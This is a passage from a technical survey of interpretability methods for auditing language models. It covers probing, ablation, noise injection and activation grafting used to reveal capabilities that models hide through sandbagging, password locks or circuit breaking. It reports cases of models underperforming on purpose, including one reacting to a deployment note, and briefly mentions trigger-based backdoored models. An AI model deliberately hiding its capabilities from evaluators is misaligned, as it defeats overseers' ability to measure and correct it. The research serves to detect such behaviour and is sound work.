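The evidence from GPT-2 small is stronger because it includes random subnetworks for comparison. In the attention part of layer 6, the researchers found a subnetwork that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural. Removing it made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", but removing random subnetworks of the same size did no harm. The effect also held for sentences with two distracting nouns, although the mask used to find the subnetwork had been trained on sentences with one.

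Lepori and colleagues found that removing subnetworks from GPT-2 medium did not substantially harm subject-verb agreement, even though linear probes could read the subject's number throughout the network. They suggest that several layers may compute the number redundantly. They say that circuit probing can provide evidence that a model performs a computation, but cannot yet provide evidence that a real-world model lacks one.

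### The gap between decodable and expressed information

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared what probes can read from four open-weight models with what the models write when asked. The probes predicted "capability requirements", meaning what a user's request requires, not what the model can do. Each request had three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. A request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest one meets all three criteria.

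The researchers trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, using each model's state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. They then tested the probes on 920 other requests. For comparison, they gave each model the definitions and four worked examples and asked it to label the same 920 requests. An answer counted as correct only if all three labels were right.

| Model | Probe | Model's written answer | Gap (points) |
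|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 26.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 32.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% | 25.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.3% | 38.2 |

In Llama, the gap came mostly from the question about outside information, where the probe scored 97.3% and the written answers 78.8%. On whether a request changes something in the world, the probe scored 99.2% and the written answers 98.0%.

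These gaps probably overstate how much the models leave unexpressed. A simple classifier that used only the words and letters of the requests scored 86.0%, which is 17 to 32 points above the models' written answers and only 6.5 to 8.8 points below the probes. Much of the gap may arise because training on 1,600 labelled examples conveys the labelling scheme better than a prompt with four examples does.

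Better evidence comes from 220 requests with misleading wording. For example, one mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look something up, but the figure requested is already in the text. The probes labelled 58% to 62% of these requests correctly, compared with 39% for the best text-only classifier. The models' states evidently contain information that these classifiers could not extract from the text.

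Choo and colleagues caution that they used one fixed prompt, and that other prompts or further training might close the gap. They also did not test whether the models use the information when choosing tools. The form of a request can greatly affect what a model expresses. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, found no supernatural or unexplained solutions in 300 stories and pieces of advice from three models, but the models produced examples in response to 80% to 87% of direct requests for them.

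Studies of factual questions avoid the problem of an unfamiliar labelling scheme. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured knowledge by how often a model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. In three open-weight models, internal knowledge exceeded expressed knowledge by an average of 40% in relative terms. For some questions, a model ranked the correct answer first internally but never produced it in 1,000 attempts, so an auditor who relied only on repeated sampling could miss such knowledge. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes on a Llama and a Qwen model were consistently more accurate than the models' own answers. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of cases where the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance.

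### What a failed probe adds to an argument for absence

Barez and colleagues call it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low probe accuracy that a network does not encode a property. Still, a failed linear probe does narrow the possibilities. The probe searches over all weighted sums of a state, and a neuron also computes a weighted sum before applying its threshold. If the probe fails despite plenty of balanced data, probably no single neuron that reads this state can separate the two cases well. Several neurons together still might, as the nonlinear probes did on Othello-GPT.

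A probe's failure to find a property is stronger evidence that the information is absent if the failure persists across layers, token positions, and label definitions, and with nonlinear probes. The auditor should also estimate the procedure's miss rate by running it on properties the model is known to encode.

The choice of inputs limits probing more strictly. Barez and colleagues describe a probe on a model trained to misbehave when its prompt contains a trigger. The researchers built the probe from how the model's states differed between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe almost perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. None of the examples used to build the probe contained the trigger, but some of the test prompts did. If a component computes something only after a trigger, its states on other prompts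 may hold no trace of it, so a failed probe on those prompts is no evidence that the component lacks the capability.

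## Changing components directly to bring out a capability

An auditor who edits a network's internal state can put a component into conditions that no input would create. Suppose the example neuron from the introduction would receive the vector (2, 2, −1) on some text, giving it an activation of 3. An earlier attention head adds (−1, −1, 1) to the residual stream, so the neuron instead receives (1, 1, 0) and its activation stays at zero. If the head does this on every text, no input search will activate the neuron, but setting the head's output to zero will.

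The searches that Graham and colleagues tested never recovered a password of two or three tokens, but an auditor who can override whatever suppresses the capability may not need the password.

### Heads that take over when others are gone

The best-known components of this kind belong to GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect-object task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) were the first to map this circuit, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to name the person who receives an object, and three name-mover heads copy that name to the output. The researchers measured success as the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences.

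To check whether they had missed any heads, the researchers removed all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This average preserved information about grammar but not about the names. The score difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18. Other heads were now contributing directly to the correct answer, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. *ObserverBench* (2026) reproduced the effect by ablating the name movers as a group.

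In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The behavior of those last two heads in the intact model would not have suggested that they could act as backups.

The experiment worked because the researchers already knew which heads to remove. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which can form 487,344 groups of three. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected their circuit and the full model differently, since a large difference means that something outside the circuit can do the same job. Random sets produced only small differences. Adding one head at a time to the set, always the one that increased the difference most, produced differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score difference.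 An adversarial search can therefore choose which components to remove as well as which inputs to try.

Testing on more varied text would also have revealed the backup heads' ability, since *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that they sometimes move names on other text in the intact model. They start to move names on the indirect-object task if researchers feed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backup heads seem to respond to a state of the residual stream that the name movers usually change before it reaches them.

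### How much of the repair is real

To measure self-repair, that paper compares a head's direct effect on the correct token's score with how far that score falls when researchers ablate the head. If the head contributes 0.5 directly but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3, or 60% of the head's direct effect.

Part of this repair happens without any other component taking over. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the stream shrank 90.66% of the time when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, and every time when it was replaced with zero. Across many layers, the rescaling alone made up for about 30%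 of a head's direct effect, though the researchers treat this figure as a rough guide.

Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose the head raises a token's score by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied from text to text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

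Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But *The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

Ahmad and colleagues, who argue that ablation releases influences already present, also examined the indirect-object circuit. They could apply their method to ten of its heads. Seven responded in proportion to the change in the signal, and all seven normally worked against that signal. These heads appear to act as backups because their existing opposition weakens when the signal does.

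Their work also gives a reason to choose the replacement value carefully. Suppose a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. Let m be the midpoint of the two values. Replacing the neuron's value with v then leaves it with a signal of strength

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a),

where 1 is the original signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal of the opposite statement. If the neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to 2 removes the signal. Setting it to 0 gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which pushes the model towards "false" twice as hard as the false statement would. An auditor who sees new behaviour after zeroing a component should therefore check whether it also appears at the midpoint.

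The weights give some indication of where to look for such behaviour. Across 81 directions in four models, directions whose input weights aligned better with a key neuron's output tended to respond more strongly to a change in that neuron (a rank correlation of 0.73). An auditor could use this alignment to shortlist directions before running any intervention.

### Adding noise to the weights

Self-repair can hide the damage that an ablation does, and in a model that underperforms on purpose, damage can even raise the score. Such a model has the skill but also has some mechanism that suppresses it. If random damage disrupts the suppression before it ruins the skill, the model's answers improve at first and then get worse as the damage increases. A model already performing at full ability has no suppression to disrupt, so random damage should rarely improve its answers by much.

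Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this by adding normally distributed noise to the weights. They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, testing the model at every step, and repeated the sweep with five random draws. They divided the best score under noise by the score without noise to get an improvement ratio, which is 1.5 for a model that rises from 40% to 60%.

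The models ranged from Phi-3-mini to the 120-billion-parameter Mistral Large. The average ratio on each test was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were not sandbagging, and between 1.18 and 10.29 for those that were. A small classifier given only the ratios distinguished the two groups with 96.2% accuracy on models left out of its training.

The largest ratios exaggerate how much skill the noise recovered. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 on school science questions means that it scored below 10% without noise. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so noise that merely made the model guess would have more than doubled its score. An auditor should therefore compare the best noisy score with chance as well as with the original score. An original score far below 25% is also a sign that the model can recognise the right answers, since it avoids them so consistently. Guessing rarely helps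 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with open-ended answers, but a password-locked DeepSeek model still had a ratio of 5 on it.

In one experiment, Mistral Large had instructions to do its best on 30 mathematics problems, but it came across a note saying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of the problems. Two noisy copies solved all 30 and, unlike the original, did not mention the note in their written reasoning. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even though picking the best of about 500 noisy copies favours lucky ones. If each copy had an independent two-in-three chance of solving each problem, the probability that any of 500 would solve all 30 is only about 0.3%.

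The method needs no examples of the model performing well, but it depends on the suppression being more fragile than the skill. Tice and colleagues caution that harder tasks may rely on more fragile skills. In their experiments, the best score kept rising as the number of random draws increased, up to 100.

### Finding the heads that lose connections

Noise damages the whole model, whereas Niyigaba and colleagues try to locate the attention heads most affected by sandbagging. They treat the heads as a network, much as neuroscientists study which brain regions are active together. Their method works as follows:

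1. Give the model the same 400 exam questions under two prompts, one that instructs it to answer correctly and one that gives it an incentive to answer wrongly. Record every head's output at the last token of the prompt.
2. For each pair of heads, measure how much their outputs vary together across the questions.
3. Under each prompt, connect the 25% of pairs that vary together most. The two networks then have the same number of connections, but these may join different heads.
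4. Use a separate set of honest answers to sort the heads into communities, which are groups with many connections among themselves. Keep the same communities for both networks.
5. For each head, find the share of all other heads that are both connected to it and in its community. Subtract the honest share from the sandbagging share.
6. Select the heads with the largest losses, taking more from larger communities, and set their outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt.

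Each head's output is a vector, so the second step requires more than an ordinary correlation. The researchers find combinations of the two heads' outputs that are as strongly correlated as possible. If these correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, the strength of the connection is

S = −½ Σᵣ log(1 − ρᵣ²).

Strong correlations count for much more than weak ones. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 give a strength of 0.97, while 0.3 and 0.1 give only 0.05.

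In the fifth step, for example, if a head in a 101-head model has 12 connections within its community under the honest prompt and 5 under the sandbagging prompt, its share falls from 12% to 5%, a loss of 7 percentage points.

The researchers studied four models with 20 to 70 billion weights, using four methods of finding communities. The average share fell during sandbagging in all 16 combinations of model and method, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest prompt changed the share by at most 0.24 points.

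Ablating any set of heads might disrupt sandbagging, so the researchers compared their selection with three kinds of random selection. One drew heads from the whole model. Another matched the number of selected heads in each layer, in case only the layers mattered. The last matched how many connections the heads had, in case any well-connected heads would work. In all 16 combinations, ablating the selected heads recovered more of the suppressed performance than the average of 20 random draws of each kind. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points.

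In the two models where the researchers checked, the selected heads were active under the honest prompt, with outputs 9% to 20% larger than those of random heads in the same layers. Ablating other heads with outputs of similar size did not reproduce the recovery.

### The Mistral-24B results

Niyigaba and colleagues combined the ablation with a prefilled answer, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply so that it commits to answering correctly. They also replaced the ablation with a small learned change. If z is a selected head's output, the new output is

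z′ = gz + u(v · z),

where g is a number and u and v are vectors. Training starts with g and u at zero, which is the same as ablating the head, and then adjusts g, u and v to make correct answers more likely. These learned offsets leave the model's own weights unchanged.

The table gives Mistral-24B's accuracy on MMLU under the sandbagging prompt.

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.25% |
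| Ablating random heads | 22.40% |
| Prefilled answer | 30.75% |
| Prefilled answer and ablating random heads | 30.55% |
| Prefilled answer and ablating selected heads | 36.75% |
| Ablating selected heads | 53.00% |
| Learned offsets on random heads | 55.11% |
| Learned offsets on selected heads | 71.35% |

The unmodified model did no better than guessing. Prefilling the answer added 6.5 points, and also ablating the selected heads added another 6 points. Learned offsets raised the score to 71.35%, 47.1 points above the starting level.

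Learned offsets on random heads reached 55.11%, so choosing the right heads explains only part of the rise to 71.35%. Comparing the two ablations without training gives better evidence for the network analysis, since ablating the selected heads reached 53.00% and ablating random heads reached 22.40%. Ablation also worked much better alone than with a prefilled answer, so the techniques' effects do not simply add up.

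The researchers trained the offsets on only four questions with correct answers, which could hardly have taught the model the material for a whole exam. An auditor would need more labelled questions than that, because the researchers used a set of 400 to tune their settings. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same four examples reached an average of 68.05%, but its results varied more than three times as much between runs.

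### Results on locked models

A prompt that rewards wrong answers leaves the weights unchanged, so it may be easier to overcome than suppression learned in training. Niyigaba and colleagues therefore also tested password-locked models and a tougher variety, circuit-broken models, in which a missing password changes both the answers and the internal states.

They selected heads without the password, using the locked model's responses with a prefilled answer as a stand-in for honest behaviour. Prefilling the answer recovers part of the skill. The table shows accuracy without the password for two versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions.

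| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.03% | 50.27% | 60.81% | 25.41% |
| Prefilled answer and ablation | 57.57% | 50.27% | 60.81% | 25.68% |
| Noise in the weights | 15.62% | 15.51% | 0.00% | 0.11% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.16% | 17.78% | 58.43% | 29.41% |
| Learned offsets | 52.27% | 51.62% | 57.08% | 39.19% |

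Adding noise recovered almost nothing from the circuit-broken models. It also did poorly on the password-locked ones, although it had worked on both password-locked models that Tice and colleagues tried. An auditor who relied on noise alone could therefore miss a capability that a prefilled answer reveals.

Learned offsets clearly beat a prefilled answer on only one of the four models, the circuit-broken instruct model. On the others, a prefilled answer did about as well or better, and adding ablation to it gained at most half a point. Prefilled answers are therefore worth trying before any method that requires access to the model's internals.

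The method for choosing heads mattered a great deal for a few locks. The researchers compared their method with a simpler one, which took the heads whose activity changed most between honest and sandbagging runs. Their method recovered more on all nine locked or otherwise sandbagging models, but the advantage was under 4 points on six of them. It was 32 points on the circuit-broken instruct model and 50 on a test model called Willow.

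### Resetting one direction

As Niyigaba and colleagues ablated more of the selected heads, the residual stream moved closer to its honest state along a particular direction. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) edit such a direction directly. They made 48 test models from three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. Some underperformed because of a prompt, some unless a password was present, and some when the text contained signs of an evaluation. The rest were circuit-broken.

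For each layer, the researchers ran 40 questions in both the honest and the locked condition and averaged the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The sandbagging axis is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

v = (h̄_honest − h̄_locked) / ‖h̄_honest − h̄_locked‖.

A reference graft then runs the locked model and changes its state h to

h′ = h + (t − h · v)v, where t = h̄_honest · v.

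This sets the state's position along the axis to its honest average and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), t = 3 and the locked state is (1, −2). The state's position on the axis is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the graft adds 4v, or (2.4, 3.2). The new state is (3.4, 1.2), and its position is 3.

To compare models with different starting points, the researchers use a recovery score,

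R = (grafted accuracy − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy).

A score of R = 0 means no improvement and R = 1 means full recovery. With a sandbagging prompt, Llama-3-8B answered 14% of school science questions correctly, compared with 93% with an honest prompt. The best single-layer graft raised its accuracy to about 87%, so R = (0.87 − 0.14) / (0.93 − 0.14), or 0.92.

### Which layers work

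According to the researchers' causal model, early layers add a sandbagging signal along the axis, and a later layer uses it to choose an answer. A graft that comes too early fails because subsequent layers add the signal again. A graft that comes too late fails because the answer is already present in the rest of the state. A single graft at layer ℓ should therefore work only if

last layer that adds the signal ≤ ℓ ≤ first layer at which the model commits to an answer.

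To locate the signal, the researchers measured how much each layer changed the state along the axis. To find the commitment, they compared distances between the model's states on different questions, without using the axis. Before the model commits, states that lead to the same answer letter are about as far apart as states that lead to different letters. Afterwards, the same-letter states are closer together. The layer with the sharpest change marks the commitment.

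A single graft succeeded (recovery of at least 70%) in 28 of the 33 models that were not circuit-broken, with a median recovery of 96%. The researchers chose the layer using 20 questions and measured recovery on 100 others. On a second set of science questions, grafts using the same axis and layers succeeded in 25 of the 33 models, with a median recovery of 82%.

The layer with the strongest signal predicted the best layer for a graft well, with a correlation of 0.84. The estimated commitment was a worse guide, since grafts still worked at one or more later layers in 13 of the 28 successful cases. For example, in a Mistral-7B model with a password lock, the estimated commitment came at layer 16, but grafts worked only at layers 27 and 28. Either the estimate is often wrong or the rule is too strict, so an auditor should test layers beyond the predicted range.

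One of the five failures, in a Qwen model, fits the rule well. The signal was still arriving after the answer had begun to form, and grafting the best single layer recovered only 44%. Grafting five layers recovered 76%, and grafting all the layers under study recovered 95%. But in 11 of the 33 models, grafting every layer recovered less than grafting the best one, and in one of them recovery fell from full to 44%.

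The single-layer graft failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, with a median recovery of 2%. When the password is missing, a band of layers in these models rewrites the entire state, so correcting one direction at one layer leaves most of the change in place.

### Inserting a stored context

For models with a password, including the circuit-broken ones, Tan and colleagues propose a context graft. Each attention head computes a key and a value vector for every token, and the key helps determine how much attention the token receives. The researchers run the model once on the password and store its keys and values at every layer. They then run it on a question without the password and insert the stored vectors into its attention.

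This restores full performance on every password-locked and circuit-broken model, and the researchers prove that it must. In a transformer, a token can influence later positions only through its keys and values. If these are present at every layer, the calculation at each later position is the same as if the password were in the prompt. In practice, rounding errors cause up to 2% of answers to differ.

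The proof also means that a context graft can do no more than typing the same text into the prompt. A graft is useful for confirming that the password acts through attention, but an auditor needs the password to create one, and could unlock the model by typing that password into the prompt.

The experiments with incorrect passwords are more useful. A wrong password in the same format restored nearly full performance, and so did an unrelated string between the same punctuation marks. The correct password without the punctuation restored only 60% to 70%, and the first few tokens of the password restored some performance. These locks evidently respond to a type of text rather than to one exact string, so an input search has more strings that it could find. Because some inputs restore part of the performance, the search could sometimes make gradual progress, unlike the searches that Graham and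 colleagues ran on longer passwords.

### Working without honest behaviour

A reference graft requires the model's honest state, which is unavailable when the model is sandbagging. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) construct a substitute from questions with known answers. For each question, they set target scores that put the correct letter first. They then look for a single vector that moves the scores towards these targets when added to the model's state on every question. At each of 40 steps, they calculate how the scores respond to small changes in the state and use only the five directions with the strongest effect. The shifted states replace the honest ones in the graft formula.

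With 40 labelled questions, this raised the average accuracy of six locked models from 5% to 85% on new questions. Fine-tuning on the same questions reached 88%, and the honest models scored 92%. Using all the available directions, which lets the vector match the target scores exactly, gave 92% accuracy on the labelled questions but only 61% on new ones. This suggests that the vector had adapted to those particular questions.

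The resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the sandbagging axis, but it raised accuracy to 72% and 82% on two password-locked models, while a graft along the axis never exceeded 3% at any layer. A single direction can therefore release the capability even when a reference graft fails. The six models did not include circuit-broken ones, so another direction might work on those too. Because two unrelated directions can unlock the same model, a successful edit does not necessarily reveal how the model suppresses the skill.

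### What each method requires

The methods differ most in what the auditor must already have. Here, a contrast is a pair of conditions, one in which the model performs well and one in which the same model performs badly.

| Method | Contrast | Questions with correct answers | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating known components | None, but the auditor must know which components do the job | To score the result | Edit internal states |
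| Noise in the weights | None | To score the result | Change weights |
| Ablating heads that lose connections | Honest and sandbagging runs, or a prefilled stand-in | To tune the settings | Read and edit internal states |
| Learned offsets on those heads | The same | Four demonstrations, and more for tuning | Edit internal states and train |
| Reference graft | Honest and locked runs | About 20 to choose a layer | Read and edit internal states |
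| Context graft | The password or similar text | To score the result | Edit stored keys and values |
| Activation Flow | None | About 40 for the best results | Edit internal states and compute gradients |

The contrast is usually the hardest requirement to meet, because an auditor who can make the model perform well has already found the capability. A stand-in such as a prefilled answer avoids this problem only if it recovers some of the skill. Noise, Activation Flow and fine-tuning on correct answers need no contrast. If the auditor has no demonstrations, noise is the obvious choice, although it can fail completely, as it did on the circuit-broken models. If the auditor has a few dozen labelled questions, Activation Flow is a better option.

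Every method in the table also needs a task to measure improvement on. The auditor can find a suppressed chemistry skill only by asking chemistry questions, and none of these methods indicates which subjects to try.

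## Telling a revealed capability from one the test created

Suppose an auditor trains a small vector, adds it to a model's internal state, and the model starts answering chemistry questions correctly. The model could get the same score if it already knew the chemistry and the vector made that knowledge accessible, if the training stored the answers in the vector, or if the training taught the model something new.

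The risk that the test created the capability grows with the number of values the auditor can adjust. A short text prompt can contain little of the answer, a set of freely adjustable vectors can contain much more, and fine-tuning can add almost any behaviour.

### Dictating text through a few vectors

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much output an optimiser can force. Fort gave a model random tokens as context, chose another random string as the target, and adjusted the vectors of the first few tokens for 300 steps to make the model continue with the target. The score was the share of target tokens the model predicted correctly.

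In Pythia-1.4B, changing one token's vector kept the score above 50% for targets of up to about 124 tokens. Changing eight vectors extended this to about 910 tokens, and Fort puts the limit at about 1,000 in some cases. The maximum target length grew roughly in proportion to the number of vectors changed.

This output shows no capability, because the targets were random, so the model could not have learned them in training. The optimiser put the information into the vectors. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each token takes 15.6 bits to specify, so a 910-token target contains about 14,200 bits. Eight vectors of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 262,144 bits, about 18 times as many.

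A single vector can also store different replies to different prompts. In the same model, Fort optimised one token's vector to produce a different random target in each of eight contexts. The score stayed above 50% for targets of up to about 17 tokens per context. A vector trained on exam questions could similarly store their answers, which may partly explain why the least restricted version of Activation Flow did much worse on new questions than on its labelled ones.

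An optimiser has far less control when it can only choose real tokens. In Pythia-70M, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to force one output token. At that rate, a 20-token prompt could dictate two or three random tokens. If a short prompt that contains no chemistry produces a page of correct chemistry, most of the information must have come from the model.

### The dormant-pathway illusion

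An edit along a single direction can also create an effect, even if the edit stores no answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens when researchers patch only part of a state.

In a simple example, a network's state consists of two numbers, (h₁, h₂). The input sets h₁ to −1 or 1, but no later part of the network uses h₁, so the h₁ direction is disconnected. The output equals h₂, which is 0 on every input, so the h₂ direction is dormant and the network always outputs 0.

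Now run the network on an input with the state (−1, 0) and patch in information from another input, whose state is (1, 0). Copying the whole state gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Copying only the part along a direction v of length 1 changes the state h to

h′ = h + (v · (s − h)) v,

where s is the state from the other input. If v points halfway between the two axes, v = (0.707, 0.707), the patch adds (1, 1). The new state is (0, 1), and the output is 1. The difference in h₁, which had no effect on the output, has moved h₂, which the input never changes. Patching along either axis alone would have left the output at 0.

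Real networks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each neuron layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity therefore cannot affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. They focused on whether the recipient's name comes first or second in the sentence. Earlier work had found that the neurons in layer 8 contribute almost nothing to this task. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They then measured how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the repeated name, with 100% meaning that the lead was gone.

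| What they patched | Reduction in the lead | Answers switched to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the direction in the neuron layer removed nearly half of the lead, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself.

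The researchers tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so it had not just memorised examples. They also trained a direction on a neuron layer with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output, which reduced the lead even more. The effect is therefore weak evidence of what layer 8 has learned. It arises because the layer sits between heads that send the position information and heads that use it.

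### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see such effects as facts about how a network represents information, and think methods for studying networks should be able to find them.

Wu and colleagues first show that the test can reject a direction that both sides accept. Makelov and colleagues' toy network turns a number x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is the obvious direction to patch. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of this direction, the output rose only to 1.8.

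If we rescale the remaining direction to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, that drop disappears and the output returns to 5. But rescaling also restores the full effect of the direction they call illusory, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. The test has more power in GPT-2, where a layer outputs 768 numbers instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The direction in the neuron layer switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. A large percentage reduction in the correct name's lead can also reflect a tiny change in probability. If the patch lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three components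 with effects of this size could together change the answer.

Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two signals that normally cancel and that the patch separates them. They think this is unlikely, because the effect also appears with random weights and because similar directions should exist in nearly every neuron layer between two communicating components. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

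Whichever label is used, an auditor can test whether any input puts the network into the patched state. In the two-number example, no input changes h₂, so only editing produces the effect. In a real network, the auditor can search for text that moves the state along the supposedly dormant direction. If such text exists and changes the output as the patch did, the network has the capability. If repeated searches fail, the auditor should attribute the effect to the edit.

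### The whole state as a reference

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a reference for all such experiments. The auditor copies the entire state at the same location from one run into the other. Copying involves no training, so it transfers only what the network itself computed there. If a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the auditor can use this reference to measure the difference.

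It may seem impossible for a part to have more effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the two states, and let w be the gradient of the output score with respect to the state. To first order, meaning that the calculation ignores curvature, copying the whole state changes the score by w · Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

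For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, so one effect can exceed the total only if the others combined move the score in the opposite direction.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state raises the score by 1, and so does copying only the part along (1, 0). Copying along the direction halfway between Δ and w, (0.924, 0.383), raises it by 1.307 × 0.924, or about 1.21. Copying along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.21, so the two effects add up to 1. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state only because it changes the second number, which does not differ between the two inputs. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect but copying along the new halfway direction raises the score by 0.5, which is the dormant-pathway illusion.

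If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the largest effect of any single direction, divided by that of the whole state, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ).

The ratio is 1.5 at 60° and 3.3 at 79.7°, the median angle that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured just before the output in tasks with two possible answers.

Training tends to find these inflated directions because DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. Exceeding the effect of the whole state therefore lowers the loss further, and the directions that do so lie between Δ and w. A squared-error objective can instead penalise any departure from the whole state's effect.

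Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion weights, using the last state before the output. Copying that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. With cross-entropy, DAS significantly exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When they started from the same directions but used squared error, the effect was typically within about 3% of the whole-state effect. Since only the objective changed, this is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess.

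Inside six smaller models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. The median change at those 4,300 locations was 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

The researchers recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

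1. Copy the whole state at the same location and measure the effect, with a confidence interval. Because some locations matter only in combination, also copy it together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and use whichever contribution from the location is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
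3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses this location.

They also advise repeating the patch with all later attention weights frozen, to see whether the edit works by changing what the model attends to. Most of their examples come from Qwen2.5-0.5B reading the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". In the table, a value of 1 means the same effect as replacing the whole review with a negative one, or the reverse.

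| Location | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio | Share of learned effect that freezing attention removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "very" in another sentence, layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | None | 12% |

By layer 10, the state of "cherished" has little influence on the answer, and the learned direction works mainly by drawing attention back to that state. Without the reference, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model relies heavily on the word at that layer.

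In the GPT-2 results, the check raises doubts about the direction in the neuron layer, which produces a 46.7% reduction, while copying the whole layer produces no comparable reduction. But the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has a larger effect than its reference (140.7% versus 123.6%). The check therefore measures how much of an effect the network produces, and cannot show whether the direction is the right one.

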